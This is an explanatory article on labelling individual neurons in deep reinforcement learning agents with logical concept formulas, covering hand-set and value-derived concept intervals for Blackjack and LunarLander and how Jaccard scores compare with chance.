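# Explaining neurons in deep reinforcement learning agents with logical concept formulas

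## What does it mean to explain a neuron in a reinforcement learning agent with a formula?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error. The trained network may play a card game or land a simulated spacecraft well, but its individual units, called neurons, have no labels explaining what they respond to. To label a neuron, some researchers record the situations in which it is active and search for a short logical statement, called a formula, that is true in those situations and false in the rest.

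Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) used formulas to explain neurons in a network that plays Blackjack. Their formula for neuron 28 amounts to "the player's sum is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21". (In their prose they give the range as 18 to 21, omitting 17.) The neuron is active for a hand worth 20, where its value is 2.044, and inactive for a hand worth 14, where its value is −1.030. Anyone who knows Blackjack can understand such a formula and look for a hand on which it fails. Whether it explains anything depends on how closely it fits the neuron and whether the neuron influences the choice between drawing a card and stopping.

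### Agents, networks and neurons

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step it receives a state, a list of numbers describing the situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent is trained to maximize its total reward over time. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A value function gives the expected total reward from a given state onwards.

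A Q-network is a neural network that takes a state and outputs one estimate of future reward for each available action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm trains such a network by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and it limits how far a single update can change the policy.

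Both algorithms use networks built in layers. A neuron takes the outputs $z_j$ of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant:

$$h_i(s) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, z_j(s) + b_i$$

The number $h_i(s)$ is the neuron's activation in state $s$. The network applies a function called ReLU to this number before passing it to the next layer. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Jiang, Huang and Zuo report activations before this step, so neuron 28 can have the value −1.030. A neuron is active when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold, usually zero. With the threshold at zero, a neuron is active when the next layer receives a nonzero value from it.

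The penultimate layer, the last one before the output, gets most of the attention in this work. In a Q-network the score of action $a$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i v_{a,i}\,\max(0, h_i(s)) + c_a$$

so each neuron in that layer adds its output times a single weight $v_{a,i}$, and one can read that weight off the trained network. A neuron further down has no such direct line to the actions, because everything it contributes passes through other neurons first. The weights still need some care. One of the Blackjack neurons has weights of −0.195 and −0.083 to the two actions. When active it lowers both scores, and it therefore favours the action whose score it lowers less.

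### Blackjack and LunarLander

The examples come from two small environments in Gymnasium, a standard software library for reinforcement learning. In Blackjack, the state has three entries: the player's sum, the dealer's face-up card, and whether the player holds a usable ace, meaning an ace that can count as 11 without taking the sum past 21. In the state (6, 9, 0), the player has 6, the dealer shows a 9, and there is no usable ace. All the entries are whole numbers, and only a few hundred states can occur. The agent can hit (draw another card) or stick (stop). At the end of the hand, it receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

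LunarLander is a simple physics simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Its state has eight entries: horizontal position $x$, height $y$, velocities $v_x$ and $v_y$, tilt $\theta$, rate of rotation $\omega$, and a yes-or-no entry for each leg showing whether it touches the ground. In one state that Jiang, Huang and Zuo examine, the lander is at $x = 0.27$, a little right of centre, and $y = 0.26$. It is drifting left and sinking ($v_x = -0.13$, $v_y = -0.30$), with a tilt of 0.13, almost no rotation, and both legs in the air. The agent can fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing; a variant uses continuous engine settings. The reward rises as the lander gets closer to the pad, slows down and becomes more upright, with a bonus for landing and penalties for crashing and burning fuel.

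A Blackjack state already consists of items that a player would name, such as "the dealer shows a 10". But six of the eight entries in a LunarLander state are continuous, and a position of 0.27 doesn't show where "near the centre" stops and "to the right" begins.

### Concepts and formulas

An atomic concept, such as "the left leg touches the ground" or "the player's sum is 20", is a yes-or-no property of a state that is not made up of other concepts. Formulas are built from atomic concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A AND B is true when both parts are true, A OR B when at least one part is true, and NOT A when A is false. The table below gives examples from five Blackjack states, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

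| State (sum, dealer's card, usable ace) | Sum is 20 | Sum is 21 | Dealer shows 10 | Sum is 20 OR sum is 21 | (Sum is 20 OR sum is 21) AND NOT dealer shows 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 10, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (20, 5, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (21, 10, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (21, 7, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (14, 5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The length of a formula is the number of atomic concepts in it, counting repeats, so the formula in the last column has length three and the formula for neuron 28 has length five.

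Whether a formula explains a neuron depends partly on its length. If the atomic concepts can tell every state from every other, any on-off pattern over a finite set of states has a formula that fits it perfectly. That formula describes each active state with a chain of ANDs and joins the chains with OR. Readers learn nothing from it because it only lists the neuron's active states. A formula starts to explain the neuron when it is much shorter than that list. The five terms for neuron 28 cover a hundred states, since they include all ten dealer cards, with and without a usable ace.

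### From one label to a formula

The idea of labelling neurons by matching them to concepts comes from image recognition. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested which human-labelled visual concept each unit of an image network best matches. They merged several data sets into one, called Broden, in which people had marked objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. They then compared the regions above the threshold with the regions carrying each label, using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04, and labelled it with only the highest-scoring concept.

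An overlap of 4% is a low threshold, but Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. They did this for the units in a network called AlexNet that human raters found interpretable. In the highest convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The gap in the lowest layer arose because Broden's colours and textures matched good human interpretations for only a minority of the units. More generally, a unit that responds to an understandable concept scores badly if that concept is missing from the data set.

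They also tested whether it makes sense to label single units at all. A random rotation of the 256 units in AlexNet's highest convolutional layer turns every unit into a mixture of the old ones, and a matching correction in the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the original units in that network matched concepts better than arbitrary directions through the layer did. AlexNet is an image network, so the result may not hold for an agent.

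Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the matching but dropped the restriction to one label. The best single label for their unit 106 is "bullring", with a score of 0.05. When up to ten concepts are allowed, the formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, excludes football fields and railings, and scores 0.17. The unit responds to sports grounds, and "bullring" was the closest single word. They found such formulas with beam search, which extends only the few best candidates found so far.

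Their image experiment covered the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that classifies scenes, and drew on 1,105 concepts. The mean score rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some gain was bound to appear, because a search that may use ten concepts can also stop at one. The final score is still modest: on average, a unit and its formula overlap on about a tenth of the area they cover together.

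A score does not measure whether the concepts in a formula belong together, so Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things; one had the formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". Among the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas of plainly related concepts, such as "sink OR bathtub OR toilet". Ten picked out a narrower version of a concept, such as water or rivers that are not blue. The remaining 28 had formulas that look like nonsense until one sees the images. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, for which the data set has no label. A strange formula can thus come from a neuron that responds to unrelated things or from a concept missing from the vocabulary,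 and the formula alone does not show which.

Units are also less likely to share longer formulas. In the image network, the proportion of labels that belonged to a single unit rose from 42% with one concept to 97% with three. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of specialization. Part of the increase must occur because there are vastly more three-concept formulas than single concepts, so two units are far less likely to get the same one by chance.

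Their second experiment is the closer precedent for the work on agents. Its network performs natural language inference, which means predicting whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The atomic concepts were mostly simple facts about words, such as whether "sitting" occurs in the second sentence, plus four levels of word overlap between the two sentences. Many neurons followed crude shortcuts. One was active when the second sentence contained a word like "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping", and its output weights pushed the network towards the answer "contradiction".

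In the sentence-inference network, the more closely a neuron matched its formula, the less accurate the network was on inputs where that neuron was active, with a correlation of −0.60. In the image network, the same correlation was positive, at 0.31. Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the concepts available for the formulas. Rules about single words are too simple for real inference between sentences, so a neuron that closely follows one is probably exploiting an accidental pattern in the training data. A close match therefore means that a neuron is simple to describe with the chosen concepts, but not necessarily that it is useful.

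A high score also does not guarantee that the formula means anything to a reader. Mu and Andreas show four language neurons side by side, and the one they mark as unclear has by far the highest score, 0.586. Its formula requires that the first sentence contain a noun and that the second not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Most pairs of ordinary sentences would presumably satisfy it.

### Carrying the method over to agents

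Jiang, Huang and Zuo took most of their procedure from the language experiment. The table compares it with both experiments of 2020.

| | Image network | Language network | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | a location in an image | a pair of sentences | a state |
| Layer | last convolutional layer | penultimate layer, 1,024 neurons | penultimate layer |
| A neuron is on when | it exceeds its own threshold, set at the top 0.5% | its output is above zero | its activation is above zero |
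| Neurons left out | none; each is on 0.5% of the time | those active on under 5% of 10,000 pairs | those active in under 5% of states |
| Link to the output | weight to each scene class | weight to each of three answers | weight to each action |
| Atomic concepts | labels that people gave to images | words, parts of speech, word overlap | properties of the state variables |

Mu and Andreas applied the zero threshold after the ReLU, whereas Jiang, Huang and Zuo report activations before it, but both conventions select the same active states. With a threshold at zero, neurons can differ widely in how often they are active, so some filter is needed. The filter could be a bigger drawback in an agent than in a language network. A neuron that is active only in rare emergencies, such as the last moments before a crash, may well fall below the 5% cutoff and never receive a formula.

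The last row of the table is the hard part to transfer. Image researchers had large collections labelled by hand, and sentences are already divided into words, but a list of velocities and angles has no such vocabulary. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, had already encountered this problem in networks that control robots. In image work, they note, researchers can assume known factors such as object type or viewing angle, but nobody knows beforehand which behaviours will emerge in a robot. One neuron might track the phase of a walking gait and another the recovery from a slip, but no data set has labels for either.

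They therefore derived the concepts from the neurons. They recorded runs of a trained policy and fitted, for each neuron, a decision tree that predicts the neuron's response from the state. At each step, a decision tree checks whether a state variable is below a threshold, and the result determines the next check. Every route from the top of the tree to a final prediction is a chain of threshold conditions joined by AND, which is a formula of the kind described above. They also trained a classifier to predict the route from the neuron's response, because a robot in use may not have access to its full state.

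Trees of this sort fit their thresholds to each neuron, whereas Jiang, Huang and Zuo fix one set of atomic concepts for the whole network and then search for combinations. Thresholds fitted to a single neuron should follow it more closely, but two neurons may end up with boundaries at 0.21 and 0.24, and a reader cannot tell whether the difference matters. A shared set of concepts makes neurons comparable, but a neuron whose real boundary falls between the available concepts gets a poor or clumsy formula, as the detector of vertical rails did.

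Most of the direct evidence about formulas for neurons in reinforcement learning agents comes from a paper by Jiang, Huang and Zuo, which has two versions that construct the atomic concepts differently. In the February 2025 version, which contains neuron 28, they designed the concepts by hand and left automatic construction to future work. In a later revision, they constructed the concepts automatically by cutting the range of a state variable into intervals at the points where the agent's own estimate of future reward changes most. The revision also lists manual feature engineering as a weakness of earlier approaches, a criticism that applies to their February version too. Because the vocabulary of concepts limits what any formula can express, a result from one version may not hold for the other.

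### Two senses of faithfulness

Researchers often call an explanation faithful when it reflects what a network really does. When the explanation is a formula for a neuron, "faithful" can mean two different things.

Descriptive faithfulness is how well the formula predicts when the neuron is active, including on states not used to find the formula. The formula for neuron 28 would not be very faithful in this sense if the neuron were also active at a sum of 12 whenever the dealer shows a 4, or if it matched the neuron's activity only for hands in the data the researchers collected.

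Causal faithfulness is the extent to which the neuron, as the formula describes it, produces the agent's decisions. A formula can describe a neuron accurately without being causally faithful. If a copy of neuron 28 had zero weights to both actions, the formula would describe the copy as well as it describes the original, but the copy would have no effect on play. In less extreme cases, several neurons carry the same information, so removing any one of them doesn't change how the agent plays.

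Even a formula that perfectly describes when a neuron is active leaves out how strongly it activates. To compare a neuron with a formula, researchers reduce its activation to on or off, so 0.1 and 5 count the same. But the output layer uses the actual value, so an activation of 5 adds fifty times as much to an action's score as one of 0.1. These differences in strength could decide between two actions with similar scores.

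Mu and Andreas made much the same distinction about their own results. They had evidence that neurons' behavior correlates well with concepts people understand, and they used some of the formulas to construct inputs that change a network's answer. But they warned against treating such explanations as causal proof that a model encodes a concept. They also warned against concluding that a model lacks a concept because no neuron has a formula for it, since a concept can be spread over many neurons.

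Replacing a neuron with its rule tests the causal claim more directly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports such a test on OthelloGPT, a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello and is not a reinforcement learning agent. Decision trees described a substantial fraction of its neurons well, mostly in layers 5 and 6. When the trees replaced those neurons, the network kept most of its accuracy, which shows that the rules had captured most of what the neurons contributed to the rest of the network. Ablating the neurons, which means fixing their output so that it no longer varies with the input, made specific parts of the network's play worse, which shows that the neurons mattered.

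## Where do the basic concepts and their intervals come from?

A formula search can only combine existing atomic concepts, so researchers have to define those concepts first. In the February version of *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Huang and Zuo chose the interval boundaries for LunarLander's continuous variables by hand. In the revision, they computed the boundaries from the agent's value estimate.

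### Boundaries chosen by hand

For Blackjack, the February version has one atomic concept for each player's sum from 1 to 21, one for each dealer's card from 1 to 10, and one each for holding and not holding a usable ace. Any two states differ in at least one of these 33 concepts.

The drawback is that formulas can become long. The vocabulary has no concept for "17 or more", so the formula for neuron 28 lists five sums, the most terms that Jiang and colleagues allow. A neuron that is active at every sum from 12 to 21 would need ten terms, so no formula in their search could describe it exactly. With a concept for "the sum is at least 12", one term would be enough. A formula can therefore be long because the vocabulary lacks a suitable concept, even when the neuron is simple.

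Each basic concept for a continuous entry of LunarLander's state covers an interval of values. For instance, the concept $X_{(0,0.25]}$ is true when the horizontal position is above 0 and at most 0.25. Horizontal position has six intervals and height has seven. The velocities, the tilt and the rate of rotation also have their own intervals. The two leg contacts don't need intervals because they are binary.

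Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the boundaries, but most are round numbers that a person would pick. The tilt intervals meet at −0.15, 0 and 0.15, which are symmetric around upright. The vertical speed intervals get narrower as the descent gets gentler, and include −1 to −0.4, −0.4 to −0.2 and −0.2 to −0.1. These intervals are easy to read, but another researcher could have picked different round numbers and obtained different formulas for the same neurons, and the method provides no way to determine which choice is better.

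### Boundaries taken from the agent's value estimate

Value-sensitive intervals put boundaries where the agent's estimate of future reward jumps, so that each boundary separates good states from bad ones. If the estimate stays about the same across a range of vertical speeds, a boundary inside that range would separate states that are worth about the same.

To find a jump, one lists the probing states with their vertical speed and their estimated value, and tries out cuts. A cut $c$ divides the $n$ states into a left group of $n_L$ states and a right group of $n_R$ states. A useful cut leaves similar values within each group, so the measure is how much it reduces the variance, the average squared distance of the values from their mean:

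$$\Delta(c) = \mathrm{Var}(V) - \frac{n_L}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(V_L) - \frac{n_R}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(V_R)$$

Here $V$ is the values of all the states, and $V_L$ and $V_R$ are the values of the states in each of the two groups. The best cut gives the largest reduction. Regression trees, a standard statistical tool for predicting numbers, use the same rule for their splits.

Four invented states are enough to see it work:

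| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Estimated value | 10 | 20 | 80 | 90 |

The mean value is 50 and the variance is (1,600 + 900 + 900 + 1,600) / 4 = 1,250. A cut at −0.45 puts 10 and 20 on the left and 80 and 90 on the right. Each group has a variance of 25, so the cut reduces the variance by 1,225. A cut at −0.7 leaves 10 alone on the left, with no variance, and puts 20, 80 and 90 on the right, with a variance of about 956. The right group holds three of the four values, so the weighted variance is about 717 and the cut reduces the variance by about 533. Under the rule, the cut goes at −0.45, between the fast descents and the slow ones.

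Any cut between −0.6 and −0.3 would have produced the same two groups and so the same score of 1,225. The exact position of a boundary therefore depends on which states are in the sample. With 10,000 states, the gaps between neighboring values are mostly tiny, but they can be wide in regions the agent rarely visits, so the second decimal of a threshold there means little.

### Why four intervals

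Further cuts by the same rule divide a variable more finely, and something has to stop the process. Jiang and colleagues used a reconstruction error. One replaces each state's value with the mean value of its interval and measures how far off that is:

$$E(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s}\left(V(s) - \bar V_{I(s)}\right)^2$$

$K$ is the number of intervals, and $\bar V_{I(s)}$ is the mean value in the interval that contains $s$. The error is the variance that remains within the intervals. For the four states above, it is 1,250 with one interval and 25 with two. A third interval, from an extra cut at −0.7, reduces it to 12.5. With four intervals, each state has its own interval and the error is zero.

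An extra cut can never raise this error, so minimizing it would always favor more intervals. The usual solution is to plot the error against the number of intervals and choose the number at the elbow, after which the curve is nearly flat. In the toy example, the elbow is clearly at two. Jiang and colleagues found theirs at four intervals, or three cuts, per variable. Four intervals for each of the six continuous variables give 24 interval concepts, and the leg contacts add two more.

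An elbow in the error curve is easy to see when the value estimate has one or two sharp jumps. If the estimate instead rises steadily along the variable, the error with $K$ equal intervals is $1/K^2$ of the original variance, or 25% with two intervals, 11% with three, 6% with four and 4% with five. This curve has no clear elbow, so one reader might choose three intervals and another five. The elbow may also be in different places for different variables, so a single number of intervals may not suit them all. Four is a sensible compromise between detail and a vocabulary small enough to remember, but other choices would also be consistent with the data.

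### Do the computed boundaries match intuition?

Jiang and colleagues present the computed thresholds as agreeing with human intuition. The table lists some of these thresholds beside boundaries from the formulas and examples in the February version.

| Variable | Set by hand (February) | Computed from value (revision) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position $x$ | −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.4 | −0.02, 0.12, 0.23 |
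| Height $y$ | 0.5, 0.7 | highest cut at 1.37 |
| Vertical speed $v_y$ | −1, −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.66, −0.48, 0.07 |
| Rate of rotation $\omega$ | −0.1, 0 | 0.00 and 0.004 among them |

The intervals for vertical speed support the claim. They separate a plunge, a fast descent, anything from a moderate descent to hovering, and a climb, which are categories a pilot might well use.

The intervals for horizontal position don't reflect the near symmetry between left and right. The pad lies at $x = 0$ and the two side engines mirror each other, so a lander to the right of the pad faces nearly the same problem as one equally far to the left with its sideways speed, tilt and rotation reversed. The cuts divide the right side into three parts but leave almost the whole left side in one, so a lander at $x = -0.03$, almost directly above the pad, shares an interval with one at the far left of the screen.

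The lopsided cuts have at least two possible causes. The agent's value estimate may itself be lopsided, since a single training run need not treat left and right alike. Or the agent may usually approach from the right. The formula weights each group by its number of states, so a side with few states has little influence on where the cuts fall. One could separate these explanations by adding the mirror image of every probing state, computing the network's value for each, and recalculating the cuts. If they stay lopsided, the cause lies in the estimate. In that case the odd boundaries are informative about this agent, but a person would not expect them, and they may not suit a second agent trained on the same task.

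The rate of rotation has an even stranger interval, from 0.00 to 0.004. A lander with $\omega = -0.04$ does not appear to rotate, yet its rate is ten times the width of that interval, so nobody watching the screen could tell whether the concept was true. The concept may be picking out landers that have come to rest, which hardly rotate and have a very different value from those still in the air. If so, it describes a landed craft indirectly, and the two leg contacts already do that more clearly. Counting how many states in the interval have both legs on the ground would help to settle this.

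The thresholds in the revision's text also differ from those in its table. The text gives only −0.48 and 0.07 as cuts for vertical speed, which would make three intervals, not four. It also starts the top height interval at 0.91, while the table starts it at 1.37. This affects how to read a formula that uses the interval, because a landing starts at a height of about 1.4. An interval above 1.37 covers little more than the opening moments, while one above 0.91 covers a good part of the descent.

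### What these intervals can miss

The method cuts one variable at a time, and the value of a state often depends on two together. A lander to the right of the pad should be moving left, and a lander to the left should be moving right. Suppose that only this matters:

| Position | Horizontal movement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| right of the pad | leftward | 100 |
| left of the pad | rightward | 100 |
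| right of the pad | rightward | 0 |
| left of the pad | leftward | 0 |

The variance is 2,500. A cut at $x = 0$ leaves one state worth 100 and one worth 0 on each side, so the variance on each side is still 2,500. A cut at $v_x = 0$ doesn't reduce the variance either. Making both cuts would remove all of it, but a method that evaluates each variable separately has no basis for making either one.

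Joining concepts with AND cannot fix this afterwards, because the search can only use boundaries that already exist, and the formula "right of the pad AND moving left" needs one at zero on both variables. Effects will rarely cancel this exactly in real data, and the revision did place a cut at −0.02, close to the centre. Still, the rule will tend to undervalue any boundary whose importance depends on another variable. Hand-set intervals have an advantage here, because a person who knows the task would put a boundary at the centre regardless of the variance.

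The other weakness is that an agent's value estimate and its choice of action can change in different places. Take a Q-network that scores two engines in three states:

| State | Score of left engine | Score of right engine | Value (higher score) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 48 | 50 | left |
| B | 48 | 50 | 50 | right |
| C | 90 | 60 | 90 | left |

The agent changes its action between A and B, but a cut there gains nothing because the value stays at 50. A cut between A and C gains a lot because the value rises by 40, even though the action stays the same. The second case occurs in blackjack, where a sensible player sticks on both 18 and 21 but wins far more often with 21.

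How much this matters depends on what a neuron does. A Q-network has to predict rewards as well as rank actions, and value-sensitive intervals suit a neuron that mainly tracks how well the agent is doing. For a neuron that helps choose between two engines, it would make more sense to place the boundaries where the difference between the engines' scores changes. The mismatch is greater in agents trained with PPO, where one network chooses the actions and a separate one estimates the value. Intervals from the value network then have to describe neurons in the network that chooses actions.

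### Agents that see pixels

Both versions rely on states whose entries already mean something. An agent that plays an Atari game from the screen receives a grid of pixels, but a yes-or-no property such as "pixel (40, 60) is brighter than 0.3" explains nothing. Jiang and colleagues leave visual inputs to future work. Using their method on such an agent would first require turning the frames into named quantities such as "height of the ball" or "distance to the opponent". Some quantities, especially speed, need several frames.

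Early work studied neurons without a vocabulary of concepts. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) introduced a collection of trained agents, along with tools that generate images to excite a chosen neuron.

With them and recordings of neurons during play, a viewer can see that some first-layer filters detect the edges of the screen and others detect blinking objects. The viewer assigns these labels by impression, with no fixed list of concepts to score them against.

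A game's own memory is a more exact source. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) needed true concept labels for agents that learn from images. They took the labels from the source code for three simple environments. For the Atari game Boxing, they used software that reads object positions from the game's memory, with a little noise. A researcher could cut these positions into intervals as in LunarLander. But a list of objects leaves out layout, such as the walls of a maze, and a robot with a camera has no such memory to read.

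Ye and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text, to label the concepts in 50 sampled frames per environment. It got 13% of labels wrong in DynamicObstacles and 30% in DoorKey, both small grid worlds. In Boxing it got 82% wrong, even though an answer within five pixels counted as correct, and in Pong 87%. They attributed the errors to concepts with hundreds of possible values and to physical quantities that a single frame doesn't show. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. Interval concepts are also easier to get right, since a model can correctly place the ball in the upper half even if it gets the exact coordinate wrong.

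A vision-language model can also write a program that computes the features, instead of labelling every frame itself. In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model receives a short description of a game and some example frames, and lists the features that matter for playing it. For a skiing game, these include the positions of the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal speed. A separate program divides each frame into segments, and the model writes code that computes the features from those segments, using several frames for features that involve motion. The output is a list of named numbers, which value-sensitive intervals require.

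Neither project explains the neurons of an existing agent. Ye and colleagues trained new agents that must pass their decisions through the labelled concepts, and the skiing features are the inputs to a decision-tree policy.

### Image labels without human annotators

Researchers who study image classifiers have gone further in replacing human labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) keeps the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas but uses a model to mark the concepts in the images. The user provides a list of concepts, which can include objects, parts and colours. The segmentation model CAT-Seg then assigns each pixel the concept from the list that fits it best, and a beam search looks for the formula that best overlaps with the neuron's activations.

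They tested this on 512 neurons of a network that classifies scenes, using images that people had also labelled. For the strongest activations, the mean overlap score was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with the human ones. These scores don't show which labels are more accurate, because each compares the neurons with a different set of labels, and the labelling model and the scene classifier may make the same mistakes. For the same activations, the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their concepts. Some of the differences were harmless, such as "CD player" against "video player". Others were errors by the model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

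The method is most useful where no human labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin applied it to a classifier of bird species and asked 100 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations using its concepts scored 4.30 for relevance to the task, while those using concepts from human-labelled images of general scenes, such as "pool table", scored 1.51. Users can also add missing concepts. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, which were not in the list of concepts, and its score rose after that concept was added.

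Instead of regions, CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. It gives each neuron the word whose fit across the probing images most resembles the neuron's activations. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) reports that in a test with the 20,000 most common English words, the 64 neurons received only 22 different labels, so many of them couldn't be told apart by label. *CoSy* (2024) adds that CLIP is itself hard to interpret. In *LINE* (2026), a language model proposes labels and refines them in rounds, for example by generalizing "strawberry" and "cherry" to "red fruit".

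Nobody appears to have published formulas that explain a reinforcement learning agent's neurons using concepts that a model labelled in the agent's images. The closest work is on robot policies that start from a vision-language model and learn by imitating recorded actions rather than from reward. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) named single neurons in these policies after the words each neuron makes more likely as output. They counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 words or word fragments had something in common, and found patterns about as often after robot training as before it. These names describe a neuron's effect on the output, not when it is active, and they can't be obtained for an Atari agent trained from scratch because it has no vocabulary.

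In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) took their concepts from behaviour. They located key moments in the path of a robot's gripper, grouped similar moments into events, and had a vision-language model describe some of these events with short phrases and labels such as "approach" or "release". They compared the events with learned combinations of neurons rather than single neurons, and did not use the descriptions in the scoring.

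Applying La Rosa and Gilpin's method to an Atari agent would require other changes besides a new list of words. The method compares where in an image a neuron is active with where a concept appears, which works for convolutional layers. A neuron in an agent's penultimate layer produces one number for the whole frame, so it has no location to compare. The labelled regions would first have to be converted into statements about the frame, such as "the ball is left of the paddle", and statements about movement would need regions from several frames. The segmentation model would also have to recognize a ball that is only a few pixels wide.

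## How is a formula scored against a neuron?

Researchers first reduce a neuron's activation to on or off, then count the states in which the neuron is on and the formula is true. The Jaccard score is this count divided by the number of states in which at least one of the two holds. It is easy to compute, but a score of 0.89 can indicate a close match or almost nothing, depending on how often the neuron is active.

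### From activations to a score

The table lists an invented neuron's activations in ten invented Blackjack states and compares them with the formula "the sum is 20 OR the sum is 21". The dealer's card varies, so two states with the same sum can have different activations.

| State | Player's sum | Activation | Neuron on (above 0) | Formula true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
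| 3 | 20 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 21 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 16 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 14 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | −1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | −2.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are the on/off vectors of the neuron and the formula. The Jaccard score is the number of states where both are on, divided by the number where at least one is on:

$$J = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{neuron only}} + n_{\text{formula only}}} = \frac{3}{3+1+1} = 0.6$$

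A score of 1 means that the two vectors are identical, and 0 means that neuron and formula are never on together.

The five states where the neuron and formula are both off don't affect the Jaccard score. If the sample had 90 more of them, the neuron and formula would agree in 98% of states instead of 80%, but the Jaccard score would still be 0.6. This is useful for rarely active neurons. If a neuron is active in 5% of states, a formula that is never true has 95% agreement with it but a Jaccard score of 0.

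In the later revision, *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) used 100,000 transitions (steps from one state to the next) to build the concepts and a separate set of 10,000 probing states to analyze the agents' neurons. With the activation threshold at zero, they kept only neurons active in at least 5% of the probing states, or 500. They set no upper limit, so a neuron active in 99% of states is kept, although it distinguishes states as little as one active in 1%, which the cutoff excludes.

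### What chance gives

The missing upper limit matters because the Jaccard score has no fixed chance level. If a neuron is active in a share $p$ of the probing states (its base rate), it scores $p$ with a formula that is always true, because both are on in a share $p$ of the states and at least one is on in all of them. A neuron that is active in 90% of states therefore scores 0.9 with a formula that carries no information. In the February vocabulary for Blackjack, the single-term formula "NOT the sum is 1" is always true because no hand has a sum of 1.

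Now take a formula that is true in a share $q$ of the states and has nothing to do with the neuron. The two are on together in a share $pq$ of states, just as two fair coins both land heads a quarter of the time. At least one is on in a share $p + q - pq$, because adding $p$ and $q$ counts the overlap twice. On a large sample, the score is therefore close to

$$J_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{1}{J_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} - 1$$

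| Base rate of the neuron | Unrelated formula with the same base rate | Formula that is always true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.9 |

A score of 0.5 is thus impressive for a neuron active in 5% of states but worthless for one active in half of them. The second form of the equation shows that the chance score rises with $q$, reaching $p$ at $q = 1$. A search that finds no real connection therefore tends to return very broad formulas, such as a long chain of ORs or a few exclusions.

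Jiang and colleagues give a Jaccard score for each neuron they explain but report no base rates in the text, so a reader can't tell how much of a score is due to chance. The missing base rates also affect comparisons between networks. They chose a network with three layers of 64 neurons partly because wider networks, which played about as well, had lower mean scores. They attribute the lower scores to knowledge being spread over more neurons, which may be right, but the mean would also fall if neurons in wider networks were active less often.

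### Neuron 6

The formula for neuron 6 in the Blackjack network is "the sum is not 9, not 10 and not 11", with a score of 0.89. The neuron has a weight of 0.08 to sticking and −0.19 to hitting, so it favours sticking when it is active. It makes sense for such a neuron to be off at 9, 10 or 11, because one more card can't take the player past 21 and often makes a strong hand.

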